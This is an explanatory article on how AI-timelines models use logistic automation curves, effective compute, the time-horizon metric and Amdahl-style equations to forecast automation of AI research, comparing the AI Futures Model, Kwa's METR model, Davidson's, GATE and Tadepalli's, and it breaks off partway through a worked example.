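# Sigmoid automation curves and the time-horizon metric in models of AI capability growth

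## What these models forecast and the quantities they use

Models of AI research automation use equations to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will do nearly all AI research work, and how much sooner that will happen because of the partial automation that comes first. Many programmers at AI companies already hand part of their coding to AI systems. They can use any time this saves to build better systems, which can then take over more of the coding. Nobody has measured well how large this effect is today, but a forecast that simply extends the past trend leaves it out.

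Most of these models are built around an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve that converts a measure of AI progress into the share of research work that AI can do. Some forecasters also use the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, to set the level of progress at which the curve ends.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the short history of this approach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and converted improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computation. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, kept Cotra's way of setting the target but added gradual automation before that target is reached. They split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much progress separates AI that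 can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all.

Two more recent models share that structure but differ sharply in how they place the curve. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It has 33 parameters, treats coding separately from "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and uses the time horizon to set how much progress is needed to fully automate coding. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an alternative with eight parameters, *A simpler AI timelines model* (METR, 2026). It combines coding and early research taste into one body of work and does not use the time horizon, although Kwa is the first author of the paper that introduced that metric.

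Kwa's note gives his own opinion, not a finding of METR as an organisation. It appears on METR's *Notes* page, which is labelled "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and directs readers elsewhere for the main research. Kwa says the work took about 15 hours and calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". The AI Futures Project similarly says that only some of its values are grounded in data and the rest are intuition. Both models are best read as their authors' beliefs, stated precisely enough that others can change a number and see the effect.

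The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model forecast different milestones. The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Under the working definition in a footnote to the forum version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a company that had this AI today could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with them and no AI, while using at most 5% of its computing power to run the AI. Kwa's milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development. He cannot use 100% because automation in his model approaches that level but never reaches it.

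### Progress: software efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. A company can build a more capable system by buying chips to get more compute, or by finding better algorithms or training data that produce a more capable system with the same compute. Software efficiency (S) measures this second kind of improvement as the factor by which the compute needed for the same performance has fallen since a reference date. S is 1 at the reference date and reaches 3 when the same performance takes a third as much compute.

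Both models measure AI progress by effective compute (E), which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and triples its software efficiency, its effective compute rises sixfold, meaning that it would need six times the original compute to get the same result with the old software.

The multiplication rests on the assumption that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Experiments discussed in an Epoch AI newsletter essay on the drivers of AI progress give some reason to doubt this. The Transformer (the design behind modern language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If efficiency gains grow with scale like this, S has no single value, and part of what researchers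 record as software progress comes from a few old ideas that improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

The speed of software progress is also very uncertain. The essay collects estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large mass of data, that range from about 1.1× to 300× per year. Its author's best guess for training as a whole is 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Kwa assumes 5× per year at the start of 2026, which is well within that interval, but the interval is so wide that it gives the assumption only weak support.

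### Results: automation share, uplift and time horizon

The automation share (f) is the fraction of a defined body of work that AI can do. The curve in the AI Futures Model covers coding, while Kwa's covers AI research and development as a whole, so a 50% share in one model is not equivalent to a 50% share in the other.

Uplift is how many times more gets done with AI than without. If AI does 40% of a household's work, cutting it from ten hours to six, the people there could look after 1.67 homes in their original ten hours. This is parallel uplift, which counts the benefit of AI as additional workers. Serial uplift counts it as faster work and is usually smaller, because adding workers does not speed up every task. For example, a roast that needs two hours in the oven takes two hours however many cooks there are. By the same arithmetic as in the household example, Kwa's guess that AI could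 do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026 is equivalent to a guess that parallel uplift was between 1.33 and 2.

Uplift is more closely related to the question these models address than any test score is. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo writes that he would have preferred to extrapolate a trend in coding uplift, but nobody had run a good study of it every six months over the previous few years. The AI Futures Project therefore used the time horizon, for which a trend existed.

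The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour, however long the AI itself takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and tried it on 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A hard one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A time horizon needs to be reported with its probability, because the 80% horizons in that paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

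In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa explains that the time horizon measures the amount of human labour an AI can replace, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually much quicker than the human. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs a person to step in half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more human time. Estimating uplift from a horizon would require records of how much time people working with AI spend prompting, waiting, checking, and writing code themselves.

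### Multiples, logarithms and logits

Forecasters state growth in effective compute and in time horizons as multiples ("five times a year", "one doubling every seven months"), partly because the values span such a wide range. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. The second horizon is 3,300 times the first, so on a chart with a linear scale tall enough for o3, GPT-2 would be indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters also use multiples because a better training method saves a proportion of the compute, so its absolute benefit depends on how much compute the company was already using.

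On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from one second to two is as long as the step from one hour to two, and anything that grows by a constant multiple each year traces a straight line. The models use the natural logarithm (ln), on which an increase of one unit means multiplication by about 2.72 (the constant e). Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which is convenient for effective compute, the product of compute and software efficiency. In Kwa's model, at the start of 2026, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13. In ln units, the yearly growth is 1.0 from compute plus 1.6 from software, or 2.6.

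The automation share cannot go on multiplying, because it has to stop at 100%. The logistic function gets round this. It takes any number x, however large or negative, and returns a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Plotted, it is an S: nearly flat at first, steepest at x = 0, where the value is one half, then nearly flat again. The logit is the same function run backwards. It takes a share f and returns the x that produces it:

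logit(f) = ln( f / (1 − f) )

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, here the amount of work AI can do divided by the amount it cannot.

| Automation share | Odds | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On the logit scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, so equal amounts of progress add equal numbers of logits, and the table shows roughly how much progress it takes to get from one percentage to another. Going from 50% to 90% takes 2.20 logits and going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40, so the nine percentage points at the end require slightly more progress than the forty before them. A forecaster who moves the endpoint from 95% to 99% adds 1.66 logits to the required progress without changing any belief about AI.

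### Two different S-curves

Two logistic curves appear in this subject, and Kwa had a hand in both.

The automation curve shows how the share of a body of work that AI can do rises with progress, measured as the logarithm of effective compute. Each run of a model uses one curve for the whole forecast, from today's AI to the last system in the simulation.

The success curve plots a single AI model's chance of completing a task against the task's length, measured in human working time on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls from left to right because longer tasks are harder. METR fits one to each model's test results, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

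A better AI model therefore gets its own success curve, usually to the right of its predecessor's, but on the automation curve it is only a point further along a line the forecaster has already drawn. The 50% mark also means something different on each curve. An AI with a one-hour horizon fails half of all hour-long tasks, but this does not put it halfway up the automation curve. One reason, according to METR's note on limitations, is that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

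### How the quantities connect

An AI company's effective compute rises when it acquires more compute or its researchers find better software. Higher effective compute raises the automation share. As AI does more of the research, the next software improvement arrives sooner than the human staff alone could have delivered it. That improvement raises effective compute again, and the cycle repeats.

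Kwa and the AI Futures Project each set compute growth outside this loop, on a schedule fixed in advance, and neither model has AI designing better chips or enlarging the economy that pays for them. Software improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether faster research outpaces this growing difficulty or only keeps up with it in a given year depends partly on the steepness of the automation curve at the point AI has reached, which is how much more of the work AI takes over for each further multiple of effective compute.

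## The curve from effective compute to the share of work automated

Both main models calculate the share of work automated as a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. They differ in whether the curve ever reaches 100%. Other forecasters have used curves with quite different shapes, which differ most over the last tenth of the work.

### Kwa's formula and its odds form

In his note for METR, Kwa gives the automation share as

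f = σ( v (ln E − ln E<sub>50</sub>) )

E<sub>50</sub> is the midpoint, the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research and development. The slope, v, is how much the logit of the share rises when ln E rises by one. Because ln E − ln E<sub>50</sub> = ln(E/E<sub>50</sub>), the share depends only on the ratio of E to the midpoint.

Taking the logit of both sides removes σ and leaves logit(f) = v ln(E/E<sub>50</sub>). Raising e to the power of each side then gives the odds:

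f / (1 − f) = (E / E<sub>50</sub>)<sup>v</sup>

The odds are therefore proportional to a power of effective compute. If the exponent v is 0.5, an AI with 100 times the midpoint's effective compute has odds of 10 to 1, which is a share of 91%. Another hundredfold increase brings the odds to 100 to 1 and the share to 99%.

In the first version of METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa described the share as a sigmoid in log S, where S is software efficiency alone, although his formula multiplied compute by software efficiency. The revised version uses effective compute in both the description and the formula. If the share depended on software efficiency alone, a company that trained on ten times as many chips with unchanged methods would automate no more of its work. At Kwa's growth rates for early 2026, more than a third of each year's growth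 in ln E would have no effect on the share.

### How much progress the slope demands

Kwa puts the inverse of the slope, 1/v, between 1.5 and 4.2. This inverse is the increase in ln E that adds one logit to the share of work automated. Moving from 50% to 73% adds one logit, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of e<sup>1.5</sup>, about 4.5, on the steepest curve in Kwa's range and e<sup>4.2</sup>, about 67, on the gentlest. For any other share, the factor required from the midpoint is the odds of that share raised to the power 1/v.

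| Share AI can do | Odds | Rise in E from the midpoint if 1/v = 1.5 | Rise if 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 4.5× | 67× |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27× | 10,000× |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 83× | 230,000× |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 985× | 240 million× |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 32,000× | 4 trillion× |

The two columns differ by a factor of 15 in the first row and by a factor of about 245,000 at 99%. A modest error in the slope near the middle of the curve becomes an enormous one when a forecaster extends the curve to 99%. In time the disagreement is smaller, because effective compute grows by multiplication. At a constant thirteenfold a year, Kwa's rate for early 2026, a 985-fold rise takes 2.7 years and a 240-million-fold rise takes 7.5. (Growth does not stay constant in his model, and later sections deal with the dates.)

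Software may also have too little room for improvement to produce a 240-million-fold rise. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its model, sets the default limit on software efficiency at 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. Epoch AI calls this limit highly speculative and allows values from 50 times to 100 million times. Under the default, training compute would have to supply the remaining factor of at least 24,000. Kwa's equations have no such limit, so on the gentler slopes his forecast relies on software improving far beyond Epoch AI's default limit.

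### A ceiling above 100%

The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic, but with a ceiling of 105%:

f = 1.05 × σ( v (ln E − ln E<sub>mid</sub>) ), up to a maximum of 1

No AI can do 105% of the coding. The figure is the level at which the curve would flatten out if it continued, and the model stops it at 100%. This happens when σ equals 1/1.05, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. Full automation therefore comes ln 20, or about 3.0, slope units above the midpoint. With Kwa's range of slopes this would be an 89-fold to 290,000-fold rise in effective compute. (The midpoint of this curve is half of 105%, so AI is doing 52.5% of the coding there. It passes 50% a tenth of a slope unit earlier.)

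With the same slope and midpoint, Kwa's curve is at 95% when the AI Futures Model's curve reaches 100%. The two never differ by more than five percentage points and would look nearly identical on a chart for most of the rise. But Kwa's curve reaches 99% only after another 1.6 slope units, or 11 to 830 times more effective compute, and it never reaches 100%. Kwa stops his simulated trajectories at 99.9999% to keep the arithmetic stable.

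With the ceiling, the hardest piece of coding is only a little harder than the pieces just before it. The share automated is still rising by nearly five percentage points per slope unit when it reaches 100%, so the last percentage point takes only 0.2 of a unit. Without the ceiling, some work always remains for people, and once little is left, each further tenfold reduction takes about the same amount of progress. The AI Futures Project needs the curve to reach 100% because its Automated Coder milestone requires the full automation of coding. Kwa prefers to leave a remainder, which he describes as a deliberately conservative assumption because it makes his forecast dates later.

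It is hard to say which model is closer to the truth. The ceiling is plausible because a company has a finite amount of coding to do, and some level of ability is presumably enough for all of it. Kwa's remainder, taken literally, also becomes implausibly small. In a company of 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, 99.9999% automation would leave two hours of human work a year for the whole staff. But some work may stay with people for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a rule that a named employee must approve each large training run. More effective compute would not remove that work, so the right curve would level off below 100%, which neither model allows.

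The 105% ceiling is a weak point, and METR's own note describes it as "somewhat arbitrary". Small changes to it can have a large effect. With the midpoint and slope fixed, a ceiling of 101% would put full automation 4.6 slope units past the midpoint, and a ceiling of 110% would put it 2.3 units past. But the AI Futures Project uses the time horizon to set the effective compute for full automation separately, so the ceiling in its model mainly changes the path to that point. Suppose AI does 30% of coding today and the endpoint is fixed. Halfway there, measured in ln E, automation has reached 78% with a 105% ceiling and 88% with a 101% ceiling. The lower ceiling produces more automation early, but the last few percent take longer.

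### Why a logistic?

One of Kwa's two reasons for choosing a logistic is that it is the simplest function with values between 0 and 1. It is convenient because its two parameters are easy to interpret, but several other functions are about as simple and give different results as the share of work automated approaches 1.

Each piece of work can be assigned a threshold, the effective compute at which AI first becomes able to do it. The automation curve gives the share of work whose threshold AI has passed, so choosing a curve means choosing a distribution of thresholds. A logistic curve implies a bell-shaped distribution in ln E, with most work near the midpoint and a little very far from it. The normal distribution is another obvious candidate and also has two parameters. With the same midpoint and the same slope there, its automation curve stays within about one percentage point of the logistic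 between 20% and 80%. But it reaches 99% with 4 to 40 times less effective compute, depending on the slope, because the normal distribution puts less work at the extremes. It would be very hard to distinguish the two curves using measurements made while AI does less than 80% of the work.

Kwa's other reason is an intuition about the upper half. Once AI does more than half of the research, he expects each unit of progress to automate a constant fraction of whatever work is left, much as a radioactive material loses a constant fraction of its atoms each hour. The odds form shows how well a logistic fits this. Rearranged for the share that AI cannot do, it becomes

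1 − f = 1 / ( 1 + (E/E<sub>50</sub>)<sup>v</sup> )

Far above the midpoint the power in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and

1 − f ≈ (E/E<sub>50</sub>)<sup>−v</sup>

The unautomated share therefore falls as a power of effective compute. Each doubling of E multiplies that share by 2<sup>−v</sup>, which cuts it by 37% on Kwa's steepest curve and 15% on his gentlest. A tenfold increase cuts it by 78% on the steepest curve and 42% on the gentlest.

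The match is poorer near the midpoint. On a logistic, the fraction of remaining work that AI takes over per unit of ln E is v times f, which is half of v at a share of 50% and still 10% below v at 90%. If AI instead automated a constant fraction v of the remainder from the midpoint onward, as the intuition suggests, it would reach 99% with between 3 and 18 times less effective compute than on the logistic. Kwa's argument supports a power-law tail, which the logistic has, but not the logistic's slower approach to that tail.

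Neither reason concerns the lower half of the curve, although Kwa's own forecast starts there. A logistic is symmetrical, so getting from 1% to 50% takes as much progress as getting from 50% to 99%. There is no obvious reason why this should hold for AI research. This might be tested against past data, but Kwa thinks his model probably can't be tested against the years before 2026, because AI automated so little of the work before 2025.

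### Curves with other shapes

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does not start from an S-curve. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated two points and the distance between them. At the upper point AI can readily perform 100% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, and at the lower point it can perform 20%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He calls the distance between the points the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation):

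gap = log<sub>10</sub> E<sub>100%</sub> − log<sub>10</sub> E<sub>20%</sub>

His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, meaning that AI able to do all the work takes 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of it. He considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He interpolates for shares in between, as he explains in the summary post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If the interpolation is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, a gap of 4 means each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points to the share automated.

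Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could take AI past 5%, while by 50% its impact might already be transformative. He also notes an upper limit on the gap. If AI that can do everything needs only 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and today's AI cannot yet do 20%, the gap must be less than 3 orders of magnitude. Ruling out combinations that violate this limit lowers the median gap in his simulations to about 3.3.

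Going from 20% to 99% automation on Kwa's logistic takes 6.0 slope units, which is 3.9 factors of ten in effective compute on his steepest curve and 10.9 on his gentlest. Davidson's best guess is therefore almost exactly at the steep end of Kwa's range, and the gentle end is well beyond the 8 factors of ten that Davidson considers plausible. The comparison is loose because Davidson's tasks cover cognitive work throughout the economy, and he thinks AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest.

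For GATE, Epoch AI published the function in full. With f<sub>0</sub> for the share AI can do at the start, T for the effective compute needed to automate everything, and Δ for the gap in factors of ten, the share is

- f<sub>0</sub>, when E is at or below T/10<sup>Δ</sup>;
- f<sub>0</sub> + (1 − f<sub>0</sub>) × ( log<sub>10</sub> E − log<sub>10</sub>(T/10<sup>Δ</sup>) ) / Δ, when E is between T/10<sup>Δ</sup> and T;
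- 1, when E is above T.

On a logarithmic scale, the curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. E is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward for the ability an AI gains from using more computation while it works on a problem.

By default, *GATE* sets f<sub>0</sub> to 10% and T to 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations, a figure from Cotra's biological anchors report with a range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>. Users set the gap, Δ, as a fraction of the distance, in factors of ten, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations) and T. The default fraction is 0.55 in the paper's parameter table but 0.52 in the heading of the passage that explains it, and users can choose values from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.55, Δ is about 5.9, so automation stays at 10% until effective compute reaches roughly 4 × 10<sup>30</sup>,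 and each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points. The fraction's definition measures the gap from 20% automation, while the ramp in the formula starts from f<sub>0</sub>, so the two match only approximately.

Epoch AI chose the ramp because it is easy to work with, and the model accepts any other function in its place. The assumption that the ramp reaches full automation matters more. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), assumes that any task can eventually be automated with enough compute and innovation, and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. A straight ramp also makes the last tasks as easy to reach as any others, so automating all of the economy's work takes only 4.6 times as much effective compute as automating the first nine tenths.

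At the other extreme, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a power law from the beginning. Writing A for the level of AI technology, he sets the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform to

α = 1 − A<sup>−μ</sup>

A starts at 1 or above, and a 1% increase in it reduces the human-only share by μ%. The curve resembles the upper tail of Kwa's, with μ in place of v, but it has no slow start. AI takes over the remaining work at the same proportional rate whether it can do 5% or 95% of all work, so the curve is steepest at the bottom when plotted against ln A. The automated share stays below 1 at every level of technology.

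Because A has no natural unit, nobody can measure μ directly. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead. He ranks research tasks by the time a human expert needs for them and weights each by the hours it takes up. He assumes that an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T<sup>−k</sup>. Multiplying the horizon by any factor therefore multiplies the share of work that only humans can do by that factor to the power −k.

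Using the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Across the range of k, that share varies from 30% to 73%.

This derivation does more than Kwa's intuition to explain why each step might automate a constant fraction of the remaining work, because it connects the tail to something measurable. It still depends on tasks that METR assembled to test AI systems, which may not represent how researchers spend their time. It also assumes a sharp cut-off, although the success curve falls gradually. There is some reason to think the estimate of k is too high. Tadepalli takes the horizon to double every 131 days, so k = 1.31 would mean automating 92% of the remaining work each year. A company whose staff did half of the research in January would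 need them for only 4% of it a year later. At k = 0.52, the bottom of his range, they would still be doing 18%.

Tadepalli acknowledges that holding μ constant at every level of technology is an important assumption, and that his model is unsuitable for studying what happens after full automation. If AI becomes better than any human at a task, the model counts this as a gain in efficiency, and the share of work automated does not change.

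The practical difference between all these curves is clearest in the progress each requires to go from 90% to 99%.

| Model | Progress needed to go from 90% to 99% | Does the curve reach 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | 36 to 24,000 times more effective compute | No |
| AI Futures Model, with Kwa's range of slopes | 4.6 to 70 times more effective compute | Yes |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson), gap of 4, straight-line interpolation | 2.8 times more effective compute | Yes |
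| *GATE*, default values | 3.9 times more effective compute | Yes |
| Tadepalli | A time horizon 3.4 to 84 times longer | No |

The rows cover different bodies of work, and the last uses different units, so the figures are not estimates of the same quantity. Still, if the straight ramp is right, the final stretch should pass almost unnoticed, while on Kwa's gentlest curve it takes more progress than going from 10% to 50%. Every figure in the table is an extrapolation.

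### What would break the shape

All of these curves are smooth between their endpoints, so a cluster of unusually hard tasks would make any of them inaccurate. Suppose 80% of AI research follows Kwa's steepest curve, while the other 20% follows a curve of the same shape with a midpoint a million times higher. When effective compute is 1,000 times the first midpoint, Kwa's formula gives 99%, but the true share automated is 79%, and it stays near 80% until effective compute has grown by several more factors of ten. Early on, the combined curve looks like an ordinary logistic with a slightly later midpoint, so a forecaster fitting the data would have no warning of the plateau.

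Research taste is the most plausible candidate for such a cluster. Kwa sees its early stages as an extension of the planning that coding already involves, and leaves out the later stages. If he is right, one curve can cover both kinds of work. But if choosing good experiments is a separate and much harder skill, the AI Futures Project's decision to model it separately is safer, and 99% automation would arrive later than Kwa predicts.

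New kinds of work cause a different problem, because they change the denominator of the automation share. If AI can do 90% of the tasks that existed in 2026, but new tasks it cannot do have since grown to a fifth of all work, its share of current work is 72%. Davidson notes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help to introduce new ones. He weights tasks by their value in 2020, which gives him a stable list but measures an economy that is already out of date. *GATE* also has a fixed set of tasks, which Epoch AI lists as a simplification. The error can also go the other way. If AI writes large amounts of code that no company would have paid a person to write, its share of all code rises without a matching reduction in the work left for people.

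AI may not acquire abilities in a fixed order as its effective compute (or technology level) rises, although every curve in this section implies that it does. Epoch AI concedes that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the quantity and quality of data. A company could collect training data for one kind of research task and automate it long before tasks that once looked easier. Two companies with equal effective compute would then have different automation shares, and no single curve would fit both.

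The best way to choose between these shapes would be to list the tasks in AI research and record when AI becomes able to do each one. Something close to this exists. According to Tadepalli, two authors at the AI company Anthropic divided the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the combined shares, not the ratings for each category, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining work is spread along a smooth tail or concentrated in a few hard tasks.

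## From the share automated to the speed of research

The speed of research depends more on the work AI cannot yet do than on the work it can. A company that automates 90% of its coding still has to wait for people to finish the other 10%, and even unlimited coding would not shorten a training run that takes three months. Both main models therefore need further equations to convert the automated share into a rate of progress.

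### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the simplest link. Computer engineers use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier housework example. If AI can do a share f of a project in no time at all, people can finish 1/(1 − f) projects in the time that one used to take:

parallel uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Uplift is 2 when AI can do 50% of the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Subtracting 1 leaves f/(1 − f), which is the odds. On Kwa's curve the odds are a power of effective compute, so

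uplift − 1 = (E / E<sub>50</sub>)<sup>v</sup>

The left side is the gain from AI, meaning the extra work it adds as a multiple of what people would do alone. If effective compute grows by a constant multiple each year, so does this gain. If compute grows thirteenfold a year, the gain grows 5.5-fold a year on Kwa's steepest curve and 1.8-fold on his gentlest. An uplift of 1.6, which is a gain of 0.6, would become 4.3 after one year on the steepest curve and 2.1 on the gentlest.

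Growth of this kind is easy to overlook at first. An uplift that goes from 1.01 to 1.02 to 1.04 looks flat, but the part above 1 is doubling each time, and ten doublings after 1.01 the uplift is about 11.

The identity depends on strong assumptions. The share must measure hours of human work, not the number of tasks. Otherwise, automating a thousand trivial tasks would seem to free a lot of time. People whose work AI takes over must be just as productive at whatever is left. Using AI must also take none of their time, which matters most when automation is nearly complete. If prompting the AI and checking its work takes a tenth of the time people used to spend on the automated tasks, uplift at 90% automation is 5.3 instead of 10, and it can never exceed 10 however good the AI becomes. Finally, the automation curve must not have a ceiling above 100%. In the AI Futures Model, AI reaches 100%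 of coding at a finite level of effective compute, where Amdahl's law would give infinite uplift.

### When one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law also treats tasks like ingredients in a fixed recipe, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Real projects are a little more flexible. A team with plentiful automated tests, for example, can manage with less human code review. The AI Futures Model allows for this with a constant-elasticity function, which economists often use to combine inputs:

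coding labour = ( average of G<sup>ρ</sup> over all coding tasks )<sup>1/ρ</sup>

G is the amount of labour, human and AI together, that goes into a task. The parameter ρ sets how well tasks substitute for each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable and their labour adds up. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the task with the least labour determines the result, as in Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Project sets ρ to −2, which allows weak substitution. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the company shifts its mix towards the cheaper one by only a third of 1%.

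Even weak substitution makes a large difference at high automation. If AI labour were unlimited and people spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, uplift with ρ = −2 would be 1/(1 − f)^1.5. At 99% automation, that is 1,000, compared with 100 under Amdahl's law. This supports Kwa's view that his assumption of no substitution is conservative.

But AI labour is limited in the AI Futures Model. When AI first becomes able to do a task, it is only somewhat faster than a human coder, and its efficiency then rises as a power of the further growth in effective compute. The company divides its AI labour among the automated tasks and can move people back to those tasks if AI is too slow. The table shows how much this limit matters for different amounts of AI labour on each automated task.

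| Share AI can do | Amdahl's law | ρ = −2, AI labour 10 times the original human labour | ρ = −2, AI labour 100 times | ρ = −2, unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 99% | 100 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten times the original labour on each automated task, going from 90% to 99% automation hardly speeds up research, because AI is now the bottleneck. Kwa assumes that AI never becomes the bottleneck. In his note for METR, he says that his assumption about labour and compute is the only departure from the AI Futures Model that makes his forecast earlier. The table suggests that assuming AI is never the bottleneck could also make it earlier.

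The elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, σ, matters less for interpreting present-day data. METR's calculator *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* puts the uplift of researchers who now produce about eight times as much code at about 2.8 for almost any σ. If the two kinds of work substitute poorly, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive, but the extra code is worth less. If they substitute well, some of the extra code came from extra hours, but each gain in speed is worth more. These effects almost cancel because 8 happens to be close to e<sup>2</sup>, so the result can't be used to predict what happens near full automation.

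### From more workers to faster work

Everything so far concerns parallel uplift. The AI Futures Model takes roughly its square root to get serial uplift, so a hundredfold increase in coding labour speeds up coding only about tenfold. The gain is smaller because extra workers duplicate each other's efforts, need coordinating, and often have to wait for someone else's result.

A company with faster coding still needs compute to run its experiments. The AI Futures Model combines serial coding labour with experiment compute in a second constant-elasticity function, where the two are slight complements. Once coding is plentiful, more of it adds little unless compute grows too. The strength of this limit is very uncertain, and the model's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times.

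### Kwa's research equation

Kwa puts the whole calculation into one equation:

S′ = ( L / (1 − f) )<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency is rising. L is human labour, and dividing it by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law. C is compute. The product of the first two factors is research output, and the exponents α and ζ determine how much it rises when the company adds labour or compute. Both exponents are below 1, so doubling either input less than doubles research output.

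The last factor is for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by S, which gives the proportional growth rate:

S′ / S = research output × S<sup>−β</sup>

Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1. At the midpoint, 0.65, research output has to rise by 57% for each doubling of software efficiency to keep the growth rate constant.

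Kwa derives α from two assumptions, that α + ζ is between 0.8 and 1 and that α makes up 12% to 35% of that sum. At the midpoints of both ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. This α is much lower than the AI Futures Model's exponent of about one half because it covers both the crowding of parallel workers and the limited contribution of labour to research that also needs compute.

With an exponent this low, automation has a small effect on research output. Raising the automation share from 37.5%, the midpoint of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 90% multiplies parallel labour by 6.25 but research output by only about 1.5. Reaching 99% multiplies parallel labour by 62.5 and research output by about 2.4 (1.5 to 4.3 across Kwa's ranges). One doubling of compute multiplies research output by 1.6, slightly more than the rise from 37.5% to 90% automation does.

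Multiplying powers of labour and compute in this way, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, implies that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour. According to Kwa, Lifland avoided it because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, and suggests that developers with infinite compute might find algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He also points out that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts, so the choice of function has little effect on the result. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on an impossible case. It is weakest for the fastest forecasts, in which the number of AI coders grows much faster than the supply of chips.

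### One year of the loop, worked by hand

This example again uses the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, with 1/v at 2.85. At the start of 2026, software efficiency is 1 and growing at 5× per year, and AI can do 37.5% of the research. Over the year, human labour doubles, compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency grows fivefold. Effective compute therefore rises 13-fold, which adds 0.90 logits and raises the share of research AI can do to about 60%. Each change affects the growth rate of software efficiency as follows.

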